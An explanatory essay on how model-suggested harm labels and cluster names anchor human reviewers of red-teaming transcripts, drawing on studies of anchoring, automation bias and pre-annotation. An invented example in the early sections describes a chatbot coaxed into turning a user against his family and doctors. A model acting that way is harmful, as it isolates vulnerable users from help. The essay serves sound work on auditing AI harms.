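# Anchoring of human annotators by model-suggested harm labels

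## What does a reviewer of model-suggested harm labels do?

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out what harmful things it will do, so that its developers can correct them. The attackers may be paid crowdworkers, specialists or other language models. A small exercise produces hundreds of transcripts, and a large one produces tens of thousands. Developers can do little with the transcripts until someone has worked out which kinds of harm they contain and how common each kind is. A language model can now do most of this sorting. It groups the attacks and drafts a harm label for each attack or a name for each group, and a person reviews the drafts. The reviewer may accept the drafts too readily and miss the kinds of harm that the model missed.

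### From transcripts to a list of harms

People sorted harmful transcripts into named categories before models did. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on chat assistants. To get an overview, the researchers converted each transcript into an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for texts of similar meaning), plotted the embeddings on a flat map and named the clumps themselves. Some clumps were predictable, such as attempts to draw out offensive remarks, but others surprised them, including a small one about animal abuse. Separately, three reviewers read each transcript in a sample of 1,000 and tagged it with up to two topics from a list of 20. The researchers had compiled the list from published taxonomies, industry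 moderation guidelines and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations. "Other" was still a common tag, and they concluded that a fixed set of tags was unlikely to be comprehensive.

The automated version keeps the grouping step but has a model name the groups. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. A model first summarises each conversation in a sentence or so. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and clusters the ones that are close together. A model then reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a short description, and analysts browse the results. In safety work, when a cluster looked suspicious, a few authorised staff read the conversations behind it. Clio mostly handles ordinary user traffic, but a team could run red-team transcripts through the same steps.

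In a manual check, raters judged the model's cluster titles accurate for 99% of 100 clusters drawn from random conversations and 96% of 83 clusters drawn from conversations that safety tools had flagged. The usual fault in the flagged set was a title too generic about the type of harm, though only about three clusters had inaccurate titles. These figures are good, but the raters could see the model's title, so the figures measure how often people accept a title. Someone who hadn't seen it might have written a different one. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a mixed cluster can receive an overly broad label that hides important subtopics.

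In 2026, Anthropic used the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to run studies for three outside research groups. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), staff read every cluster name and description before sharing them with the researchers. They removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each project. Their reasons included privacy and safety as well as quality, so these percentages don't measure how often the names were wrong. Anthropic advises researchers to treat the names as interpretations. For smaller topics, one cluster can combine several distinct behaviours. Each conversation goes into a single cluster, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic.

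The same guidance says the naming prompt favours titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so a title can sound worse than the typical conversation under it. This helps prevent names that are too mild, but it helps much less when the model has not recognised a harm as a distinct kind.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko et al., 2026) describes a newer system, built at Google, that reverses the order of work. A model extracts keywords from every document, proposes a list of topics from the most frequent keywords, and only then sorts the documents into those topics. Documents that fit no topic go into a leftover group, which can pass through the same procedure again. The leftover group is an obvious place for a reviewer to look for new harms, but a rare harm contributes few keywords, and a transcript that partly fits an existing topic may never reach the group.

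### Choosing labels and deciding on categories

"Reviewing the labels" can mean two quite different jobs.

One of the reviewer's tasks is to choose labels from a list fixed in advance. *HarmProfile* (2026), for example, sorts harmful outputs into 57 subcategories under 15 headings, such as "Self-Harm", "Privacy" and "High-Stakes Advice". The reviewer sees a transcript with the model's draft label for it, and either confirms that label or picks another from the list. If the definitions are clear, most items have a best label, and someone can later check how often the reviewer chose it.

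The other job is deciding which categories should exist. The reviewer sees a named cluster of transcripts and judges whether they share one kind of harm, whether the name describes that harm, and whether the cluster should be split in two. She can accept, edit or reject the name. There is no answer key, because the list of categories is what she is supposed to produce.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a 2026 interview study, reports that one participant fixed 22 categories before red teaming began, while another clustered the interactions afterwards and identified six types of risk. Other practitioners reuse an existing dataset and inherit its categories, as one participant did with the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails. In that case, perhaps nobody on the new project decides which categories should exist.

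If a kind of harm appears in the data but not on the fixed list, even the most careful reviewer can only label it "Other", if the list has that option. Ganguli and colleagues suggested combining a taxonomy to direct the attacks with a bottom-up reading of the results, since people may find attacks that no taxonomy yet covers.

### An invented example

Suppose a company red-teams a general-purpose chatbot and collects 600 transcripts. Software sorts them into 12 clusters, and a model names each cluster. The model names one cluster of 40 transcripts "Requests for medical advice".

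The name is right for 31 of the 40, in which the attacker wants a dosage, a diagnosis, or a way to stop a prescribed drug without telling anyone. The software included the other nine because they also mention illness, but in those the attacker plays a worried patient and coaxes the chatbot into agreeing that his family does not understand him, that his doctors are hiding things, and that he should confide in the chatbot instead. The company has no category for this harm, in which the chatbot turns a user against the people best placed to help him.

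The model could produce such a name without malfunctioning. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025), a model describes each cluster from ten randomly chosen summaries inside it and ten outside it. Ten random draws from the medical cluster would include two or three of the nine odd transcripts on average, and would include none of them only about one time in twenty, so the model would usually have some of the evidence. But it has to write one short name, most of the ten summaries concern ordinary medical requests, and the rest probably mention doctors too.

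The reviewer opens the cluster and reads its name, then five transcripts picked at random. About one time in four, none of the five will be among the nine, so she cannot spot the problem. Otherwise, she sees at least one of them. Suppose she reads a transcript in which the "patient" complains about his sister and his doctor, notices the symptoms he lists, and confirms the label "medical advice". She has made a commission error, which means she has accepted a wrong draft label with the evidence against it in view.

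She works through the other 11 clusters and hands over a list of harms that has no entry for turning users against family and doctors. She missed this harm because the model did not suggest it, which is an omission error. The commission errors inflate a count, so the company believes it has 40 attacks seeking medical advice when it has 31. The omission error is more serious because, if nobody writes a test for the missing harm, the company may release the chatbot without having looked for it again.

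A reviewer can also correct one error and leave the other. She might see that "medical advice" does not fit the nine transcripts and move them to "Other" or to the closest existing label. Every draft label she accepted would be defensible, but the new kind of harm would still have no label of its own.

This does not yet show that the draft caused her to miss the nine. A reviewer who started with 40 unlabelled transcripts might also have missed them, through haste or an unlucky sample. The draft accounts only for the extra misses among reviewers who saw it, and measuring those requires a comparison with reviewers who didn't.

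She won't see the cluster if the tool filters out small ones. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it drops small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on that protection, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example cut-off, which would remove the medical cluster before she could review it. Anthropic switches the filter off for safety work, and a red team using a similar tool would want to do the same.

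### Anchoring, automation bias and pre-annotation

Three terms recur in the research on such reviewers. They come from different fields, and writers sometimes use them as if they were interchangeable.

Anchoring is the influence of a first-seen value or answer on a later judgement. Tversky and Kahneman named the effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They found that people who estimate by adjusting from an initial value typically adjust too little, so different starting points lead to different answers. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying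 people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. Students who saw the sequence starting from eight gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw it starting from one gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from there.

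Both experiments concerned quantities, and neither involved advice from a machine. Harm labels are categories, so a reviewer cannot adjust halfway from "medical advice" towards "turning a user against his family". Researchers use "anchoring" more loosely for labels, to mean that people choose a suggested label more often than they would have without the suggestion. Extending the idea to labels is reasonable, but the wheel-of-fortune experiment is not evidence for it.

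Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching and checking for oneself. In the classic experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people without it outperformed people with it. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), so the result is limited as direct evidence about trained pilots, and more so about people who read transcripts for a living. The terms "commission error" and "omission error", which come from this line of research, carry over more easily. In a cockpit, a commission error means following a wrong recommendation when other instruments contradict it, and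 an omission error means missing an event because the computer raised no alert.

Pre-annotation means giving annotators machine-made labels to correct instead of unlabeled items. The term does not imply error. It comes from language research, where annotators corrected the output of automatic taggers long before chatbots existed, mainly to save time. Pre-annotating transcripts creates the conditions for anchoring and automation bias, but experiments are needed to show whether either occurs.

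Anchoring can happen without a machine: the reviewer might have felt the same pull if a colleague had pencilled "medical advice" on the transcript. Automation bias requires an automated aid, but it covers more behaviour because it includes failing to look. When the reviewer confirms the wrong label on one of the nine transcripts, either term could describe what happened. We can't tell which from the click alone, because it depends on why she followed the draft. "Omission error" is the better description for the missing category, because no one suggested a wrong value for it that she could have adjusted too little from.

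Wrongly accepting a cluster name also affects more transcripts than wrongly confirming a draft label, which affects only one. If a reviewer accepts "Requests for medical advice" as the name for the whole cluster, she mislabels nine transcripts at once, and she may never have opened most of them.

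## How is anchoring measured?

The rate at which reviewers accept a model's draft labels is not, by itself, evidence for or against anchoring, because it depends on how good the drafts are as well as on how reviewers treat them. A 90% acceptance rate could come from reviewers who rejected exactly the 10% of drafts that were wrong, or from reviewers who clicked "accept" nine times in ten without reading.

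One way to measure anchoring is to compare labels from people who see a model's suggestions with labels from people who don't. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had five people label each of 200 conversation excerpts with a model's suggestions on screen, and five others label each excerpt without them. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a systematic difference between their labels comes from the suggestions. This method doesn't require knowing the correct labels, so it is useful when people dispute them, but it can't show whether the suggestions made the labels more accurate.

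The alternative is to show reviewers some drafts known to be wrong and count how many they catch. This requires an answer key. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had one because their task was to read emissions figures out of company reports, and experts had already extracted the correct figures.

### Undercorrection and overcorrection

With an answer key, every decision falls into one of four boxes. Here are invented results for a reviewer who checks 100 drafts, of which 80 are right:

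| | Draft is right | Draft is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts it | 76 | 12 |
| Reviewer rejects it | 4 | 8 |

Beck and colleagues define two error rates from such a table. Undercorrection is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer accepts, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Overcorrection is the share of right drafts that she rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. Her overall acceptance rate is 88%. A colleague who accepted all 80 right drafts and 8 of the wrong ones would have the same acceptance rate, but with 40% undercorrection and no overcorrection.

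It's important to report both rates. Someone who rejects every draft has no undercorrection at all, and is useless as a reviewer.

Undercorrection doesn't measure anchoring alone, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the model's suggestion. An unassisted group is therefore worth having even when there is an answer key. Undercorrection also depends heavily on which errors the experimenter plants. Beck and colleagues found that people caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the task's rules. Mistaking manipulation for medical advice seems closer to the errors that require understanding the rules.

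This method also misses two kinds of error that matter for harm labels. Beck and colleagues count a wrong draft as handled once the reviewer marks it wrong, but with dozens of harm categories, she could easily replace one wrong label with another. The table also covers only drafts that exist. If the model never proposes a category for turning users against their families, the reviewer has no draft to accept or reject, and if she misses the category too, neither rate includes her omission error.

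### Weight on advice

Psychologists who study advice usually work with numbers. A person makes an estimate, sees someone else's estimate, and may then revise her own. Weight on advice is the share of the distance from her first answer to the advice that she moves:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In an example from Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), someone first estimates 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155. She has moved 5 of the 13 points between her estimate and the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.38. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it.

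Measuring anchoring depends mainly on knowing the annotator's answer from before she saw the model's label. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that someone whose final prediction is close to a model's may have moved a long way towards it, or may have agreed with it from the start. Without a record of her first answer, we can't tell which happened.

The ratio becomes unstable when the first answer and the advice are very close, because the denominator is then near zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore excludes cases where they differ by less than five units, and cuts off ratios at 0 and 1. Its average weights were 0.38 and 0.41 for two kinds of AI adviser, and 0.44 for a human expert. These fall within the range reported in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which found across 129 datasets that people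 moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality and 48% towards those whose descriptions suggested high quality.

People typically give their own opinion more weight than advice, as Yaniv (2004) also found in *Receiving Other People's Advice*. This is not a reason to worry less about anchoring by suggested harm labels.

The people in these experiments had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer who opens a pre-annotated transcript has no earlier answer, so she may well give the draft annotations more weight than the participants gave the advice.

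Labels also need a different measure, because an annotator can't move partway from one label to another. The usual substitute, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), is the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. This too requires a first answer, which *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, obtains by revealing the model's output only after annotators have recorded their own judgement. The switch fraction alone doesn't distinguish switches from a right answer to a wrong one from switches in the other direction, but a team can tell them apart if it keeps the first label, the model's draft label and the final label.

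Different behavior can also produce the same mean weight. A mean of 0.4 could result from everyone moving 40% of the way toward the advice, or from 40% of people adopting it outright and the rest ignoring it. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model advice-taking as a choice between declining, adopting and compromising. Annotators who give each item a single label can rarely compromise, so they are usually left with declining or adopting.

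### A simple copying model

That suggests a simple model in which a reviewer copies the draft with probability *a* and otherwise labels the item as she would have without seeing the draft.

Let *m* be the model's accuracy and *h* the reviewer's accuracy when she works alone. When she copies, she is right as often as the model is, and when she doesn't, she is right as often as she would be alone:

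final accuracy = a·m + (1 − a)·h

This is a weighted average, so it always lies between *m* and *h*. Copying improves the labels if the model is more accurate than the reviewer and makes them worse if it is less accurate, so a high *a* is not bad in itself.

Now let *q* be how often an unassisted reviewer happens to agree with the draft. A reviewer who copies agrees with it every time, so:

assisted agreement with the draft = a + (1 − a)·q

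Finally, let *p* be how often two unassisted reviewers agree with each other, and suppose that two assisted reviewers see the same draft. Both copy it with probability a², and then they are certain to agree. With probability 2a(1 − a), one copies and the other doesn't, and they agree only if the independent one arrives at the draft's label anyway, which happens with probability *q*. With probability (1 − a)², neither copies, and they agree as often as two unassisted reviewers would. Adding these up:

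assisted agreement between reviewers = a² + 2a(1 − a)·q + (1 − a)²·p

If p = 0.6, q = 0.5 and a = 0.8, the three terms are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.024, so agreement between reviewers rises from 0.60 to 0.82.

That sum does not include the model's accuracy, *m*. Two projects with these values of *p*, *q* and *a* would therefore both report agreement of 0.82, and both teams would probably consider it a good result, even if assistance improved accuracy in one project and reduced it in the other. If the model is right 80% of the time and unassisted reviewers 55%, assistance raises reviewers' accuracy to 75%. If the model is right 50% of the time and unassisted reviewers 70%, it lowers their accuracy to 54%.

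### Estimating how often reviewers copy

The formula for agreement with the draft can be turned round to estimate *a* from an experiment with an unassisted group:

a = (assisted agreement − q) / (1 − q)

Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, had analysts assign topics to school improvement plans. Agreement with the model was 54.64% without suggestions and 73.44% with them. Suggestions removed 18.8 of the 45.36 points of disagreement, so *a* is about 0.41. The analysts behaved as if they had copied about two in five suggestions and worked independently on the rest. This estimate is rough because there were only six analysts, and because the study measured agreement as the average overlap between sets of topics, whereas the copying model assumes one label per item.

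An earlier experiment gives a similar value. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to interview transcripts. The experts' average agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.439 without suggestions and 0.715 with them. If the agreement expected by chance stays the same, the same formula works for kappa and gives an *a* of about 0.49. But estimates for the four individual transcripts range from 0.23 to 0.75. Some of that spread reflects differences between people, because different experts handled the assisted and unassisted versions of each transcript. Still, neither 0.41 nor 0.49 can be assumed to hold for a red-teaming project.

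A team that records first answers can measure *a* more directly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own answer. In the copying model, that probability is exactly *a*. Reliance is undefined when the two answers match, because following the AI and ignoring it give the same label.

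### What the copying model leaves out

Reviewers presumably copy the draft more often when a transcript is long or confusing, or when the draft sounds plausible, and two reviewers will often find the same transcripts confusing. In the worked example, suppose both reviewers copy the draft on the same 80% of items and work alone on the other 20%. Their agreement is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, compared with 0.82 when they copy independently. The simple formula can therefore understate how much a shared draft inflates agreement.

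The more serious limitation is that the model cannot distinguish copying from justified persuasion. If a reviewer reads the draft, goes back to the transcript and changes her mind because she notices something she had missed, her switch raises the estimate of *a* just as much as careless copying would.

Planting known errors in the drafts helps distinguish copying from persuasion. Let *u* be how often an unassisted reviewer would give the same wrong label as a wrong draft. If a reviewer copies right and wrong drafts at the same rate *a*, her undercorrection, the share of wrong drafts she leaves unchanged, should be a + (1 − a)·u. With a = 0.41 and u = 0.2, that is 53%. If she leaves far fewer unchanged, she is probably telling good drafts from bad ones, and some of the apparent copying was persuasion.

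Guo and colleagues similarly separate two kinds of loss. The first comes from failing to tell good advice from bad, and is measured by comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but picks the best occasions for it. The second comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Two reviewers with the same *a* can differ greatly in the first loss and would then need different remedies. Calculating either loss requires right answers, which a team still deciding on its harm categories does not have.

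### Why agreement cannot certify assisted labels

Teams often report inter-annotator agreement as a sign of quality. If two people read a transcript separately and choose the same label out of many, something in the transcript probably led them both to it. But if both have seen the same model-suggested label, the suggestion could also explain their agreement. For example, two reviewers who see the suggestion "Requests for medical advice" may both confirm it for a transcript about a manipulated patient, and their agreement would count as evidence that the label is correct.

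Cohen's kappa does not correct for agreement caused by a shared draft. It subtracts only the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. With four equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.25, and kappa in the worked example would rise from 0.47 to 0.77 whether or not the drafts were right. Akter and colleagues saw a rise of this kind, from 0.57 to 0.71.

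Schroeder and colleagues argue that giving several annotators the same suggestions inherently raises their agreement, so researchers who cite higher agreement need separate grounds for thinking that the model's judgements are better than people's. Beck and colleagues add that studies reporting high-quality labels from pre-annotation have often measured quality by agreement, and may therefore have overestimated it. Agreement between annotators who saw no suggestions still helps show how clear the categories are, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the assisted labels.

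### Scoring a model against labels it helped to make

A similar problem arises when a team uses the reviewed labels to grade the model that drafted them. If the model scores *q* against labels from unassisted reviewers, it scores a + (1 − a)·q against labels from assisted reviewers, where *a* is the rate at which they copy its drafts. With the values from the worked example, the score rises from 50% to 90% although the model hasn't changed. A model that matched unassisted reviewers 10% of the time would score 47% if reviewers copied its drafts at a rate of 0.41. The evaluation is circular because it partly measures how often reviewers copy the drafts. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the model's topic assignments matched the experts' 44.0% of the time when the experts had worked alone and 71.4% of the time when they had seen its suggestions.

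Researchers found this circularity well before language models drafted labels. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested two parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. For each of 360 sentences, one trained annotator corrected another person's analysis, a second corrected the Turbo parser's output, and a third corrected the RBG parser's output, which produced three answer keys. On the key made entirely by people, the parsers tied at about 82%. On the key made from Turbo's drafts, Turbo scored 89% and RBG 85%. On the key made from RBG's drafts, RBG scored 88% and Turbo 84%. An evaluation that used only one of the parser-based keys would therefore have favored whichever parser supplied the drafts.

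Each parser also scored higher on the other parser's key than on the human one, apparently because the two programs shared some tendencies. Grading a different model from the one that wrote the drafts therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Language models may well share tendencies too. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better than either matched those of unassisted annotators.

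Berzak and colleagues checked whether the drafts had improved the answer key, which would make the higher scores the accurate ones. They asked additional annotators, who did not know where each analysis came from, to rank the versions wherever they differed. The annotators preferred the human-based version to the Turbo-based one in 62% to 64% of cases, depending on the type of label, and to the RBG-based one in 57% to 61%. Their preference for the human version was much weaker where a reviewer had approved an analysis that both parsers shared. The drafts had therefore made the key somewhat worse, mostly through errors that only one parser made.

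Harm categories often lack the detailed rules that grammar has, so the size of these effects may not carry over to red-team data. The circularity does carry over, because it requires only that reviewers sometimes copy the model's suggestions. It is hardest to notice when a whole category is missing. If the model never proposes a harm and the reviewers don't add it, the harm is absent from both the drafts and the answer key, so the model isn't penalized for missing it.

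## Do reviewers accept suggested labels when choosing from a fixed list?

Reviewers often accept suggested labels, at least when people could reasonably disagree about the right one. They seem to correct a good deal more when the answers are clearer or the suggestions are visibly poor. The strongest evidence of acceptance comes from an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, which is also closer than most to the task of sorting red-team transcripts into a fixed list of harms.

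### Crowdworkers and disputable labels

Schroeder and colleagues took 200 excerpts, averaging about 600 characters, from recorded conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Community workers had already written a codebook, a list of labels with definitions and examples. It had 20 labels under seven headings, such as "Employers" for a speaker who mentions a workplace as a factor in a health decision. Annotators could tick as many labels as applied, or none. For a partial replication, the researchers used 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston and a second codebook of 41 labels.

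Schroeder and colleagues preregistered the experiment, meaning they put their predictions on record before running it. The annotators were crowdworkers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They reported 410 annotators in the preprint but 350 in the abstract published in the conference proceedings. The figures here come from the preprint.

Each annotator labelled about 20 excerpts in only one condition, and five annotators labelled each excerpt in each condition. The control group saw only the excerpt. A second group also saw a line reading "Suggested tags:", followed by GPT-4's labels. A third group saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. A fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the answer boxes. Under the instructions, annotators who saw suggestions could choose whether to use them.

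The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators also chose. This share depends on how many of the five annotators had to choose a label for it to count.

| Annotators who chose the label | No suggestions shown | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions. Pre-highlighting, the most prominent display, produced the most unanimity (the 38% in the bottom row). Disclosing that the labels came from AI did little to prevent anchoring, since the majority chose at least 81% of the suggested labels in every version. When the researchers repeated the text version with labels from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, the majority chose 65% of them.

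The majority figures make the effect on each person look bigger than it was. Suppose every annotator has a 45% chance of choosing a suggested label. At least three out of five will then choose it 41% of the time, and 84% of the time if each person's chance rises to 70%. So the majority's acceptance rate can double when each person's chance rises by only 25 points. That rise corresponds to a copying rate of about 0.45, close to the rates in the studies of policy interviews and school plans. The calculation is rough because it treats every label as equally obvious, and the actual rates of unanimity show that some labels were much more obvious than others. But it does mean that having five people vote amplifies the influence of a shared draft instead of diluting it.

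Schroeder and colleagues also scored GPT-4 against the annotators' majority labels, using the F1 score. F1 combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that match the people's, and recall is the share of the people's uses that the model also found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 measures how closely a model's labels match people's, with 1 being a perfect match. If a model gives a label to 20 excerpts and people give it to 10, with 8 in common, precision is 0.40 (8 of 20), recall is 0.80 (8 of 10) and F1 is 0.53. GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 labels was 0.47 against the control group and 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. These increases illustrate the circularity of grading a model against labels that the model helped to make.

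The averages combine labels with very different results. For "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships", a label about community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. For "Unmet community needs", it rose only from 0.45 to 0.55, which suggests that annotators often overruled the model on that label. For "Discussion of post-pandemic future", it stayed at 0.81.

### A rare label that became common

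In the control group, the majority gave the label "Basing decisions on data" to only 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of the three personal motives for a vaccine decision. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, the majority gave it to 19, and it tied for second. Someone who read only the second set of labels would get a different idea of why these New Yorkers got vaccinated.

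It isn't clear which number is closer to the truth. GPT-4 may have applied "data" more loosely than the annotators would have, and its suggestions may have drawn them towards that reading. But some of the 15 extra excerpts could also be real cases that the control group missed, because a label that people easily overlook will seldom be chosen by three out of five annotators. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators who labelled more than 10,000 items seldom gave a wrong label but often left out a right one. In a later check of items on which the model and the annotators had disagreed, the annotators had often found only about half the cases of a label. The check concentrated on difficult items, so the usual miss rate was presumably lower.

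A red team's counts could have the same problem. If reviewers find 4 attempts at emotional manipulation without drafts and 19 with them, the team might give that harm much more attention in the second case, even if nobody was careless.

### Slower work and higher confidence

Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that suggestions would speed annotators up, but annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them, 78 seconds with text suggestions and 66 seconds with pre-highlighted ones. These timings don't support the idea that annotators just clicked through the suggestions, though some of the extra time probably went on a question about the suggestions' quality that only the assisted groups answered.

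Suggestions also made no significant difference to how often annotators failed the test questions mixed in with the task. The overall failure rate was 11.6%. However, the researchers had built these questions from excerpts whose label nearly everyone had agreed on in an earlier trial, so they could use them to detect annotators who weren't reading, but not to tell whether a suggestion had swayed a careful reader on a harder excerpt.

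Annotators who saw suggestions on the New York excerpts reported better understanding of the task and more confidence in their answers. On average, they rated the suggestions between "somewhat" and "overall" helpful and accurate, although the control group's majority had chosen only 40% of the suggested labels. So a red team shouldn't treat its reviewers' confidence as evidence that they chose their labels independently.

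The prompt in this experiment told the models to use only labels from the codebook, but three times they produced a new one, "Government", as an outside influence on health decisions. The researchers deleted it before any annotator could see it, to keep to the codebook, but noted that the theme came up often in the excerpts. Deleting the label was reasonable in an experiment about a fixed list, but a red team that automatically discards unlisted labels could miss a sign that its list is incomplete.

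### The same annotators with and without drafts

Schroeder and colleagues compared different groups of people, while Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026, *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?*) observed the same people with and without a model's suggested labels. Their annotators labelled English social media comments about the housing market for how concerned each commenter was, which factors affected affordability, and what the commenter thought was making things better or worse. They labelled one set of comments without a model, then corrected a language model's draft labels for another set.

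Agreement between the annotators was much higher in the second round. They also used the labels in different proportions and tended to combine them differently. Francis and colleagues found no similar shift in the model's own labels, which should also have shifted if the changes had come from different subject matter in the second set of comments. They conclude that the drafts made the annotators converge and eroded their individual perspectives.

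I'd expect some of the convergence to come from the drafts, but the order of the rounds makes it hard to say how much.

By the second round, the annotators had already labelled a whole set of comments. They may have learned where the boundaries between labels lay or discussed hard cases, and either could raise agreement without model suggestions. Fatigue could also have made them more likely to accept a suggested label. But the order could also have hidden part of the effect, because people who had formed their own habits in the first round may resist suggestions better than newcomers. The standard remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the annotators start with suggested labels and half start without them.

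Two other studies suggest that practice isn't the whole explanation. In a study of German tweets described below, seven students labelled tweets in two rounds without any suggestions, and their agreement barely changed, with a kappa of 0.48 in the first round and 0.47 in the second. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* describes a counterbalanced pilot study in which 18 annotators marked where events in ambiguous videos began and ended and labelled them, for instance as "normal" or "abnormal". Machine-made drafts cut the average annotation time by 23% and made the annotators more consistent with each other, but their annotations matched a human consensus about as closely with the drafts as without them. The drafts came from a system built on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, so the result applies to language-model drafts only by analogy.

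### Why older studies were more reassuring

Most early studies of pre-annotation were favourable. Fort and Sagot (2010) gave annotators automatic drafts of part-of-speech tags, which mark words as nouns, verbs and so on. The drafts saved time even when they were only moderately accurate, and they didn't reduce the annotators' accuracy or agreement. The drafts influenced how the annotators worked, but Fort and Sagot measured no clear bias in the labels.

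Rehbein and colleagues (2009) planted errors in some of their draft annotations of semantic frames, which are labels for the kind of scene a word evokes, such as buying or moving. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) reports that pre-annotation improved quality in the 2009 study and that annotators made the same kinds of mistakes with and without it.

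The main exception in this older work is the parser experiment by Berzak and colleagues (2016), in which reviewers leaned towards the output of whichever program had supplied the draft. Berzak and colleagues may have detected an effect that others missed because they compared the reviewers' errors with drafts from two different programs. Overall accuracy can stay the same while the remaining errors come to resemble the program's.

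Many of these studies used expert annotators. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), who are not the team behind the emissions experiment, examined whether untrained people would do as well. They had 21 students sort tweets into four categories: unrelated to government measures against the pandemic, neutral about them, supportive or opposed. One group of seven worked without suggestions. A second saw suggestions from a small language model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. A third saw suggestions from a model that kept learning from each student's own answers.

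On 60 test tweets with expert answers, the first group was right 71% of the time, the second 91% and the third 83%. The suggestions on those tweets were right 97% of the time for the second group and 94% for the third, probably because the tweets came from the 200 that the experts had labelled for training. A student in the second group who accepted every suggestion would have scored 97%, so the test shows very little about what students do with wrong suggestions.

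Their behaviour on new tweets is more informative. The second group accepted about 72% of the model's suggestions, and the model had been right on only 68% of the expert-labelled tweets held back from its training. They changed 99 tweets from "neutral" to "unrelated". The model had suggested "neutral" for a tweet about a protective suit Naomi Campbell wore on a trip, apparently because the tweet contained the word "measures", though it had nothing to do with government policy. The acceptance rate stayed level over the two rounds, so there was no sign that students came to trust the model more.

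Beck and colleagues reasonably conclude that the students remained critical. But the new tweets had no expert labels, so nobody knows how many wrong suggestions the students accepted. The researchers also removed one student from the third group, who had spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. That makes sense for producing a good dataset, but not for measuring how often reviewers accept suggestions without reading, because this student was the clearest case and one of only 14 who saw suggestions.

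### What might reconcile the results

The studies differ in several ways, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The most plausible one is that the right answer was clearer in some studies than in others. Anyone who reads the tweet about Naomi Campbell can see that the suggested label is wrong. It is harder to say whether a speaker who mentions a clinic's leaflet is talking about "Health Education & Support", so a reviewer who finds that label suggested has no strong reason to remove it. Schroeder and colleagues chose their task because it was ambiguous, and agreement among annotators in an earlier trial was only low to medium.

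However, people can check poorly even when a clear right answer exists. Every item in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues had a correct figure, and people still missed most of the subtler errors. Good checking may depend instead on how easily the reviewer can see the error.

Wrong labels on red-team transcripts are probably obvious in some cases and hard to spot in others. Reviewers would immediately notice "privacy" on a request for bomb-making instructions, but "medical advice" would not stand out on a transcript in which a patient is coaxed into distrusting his doctors.

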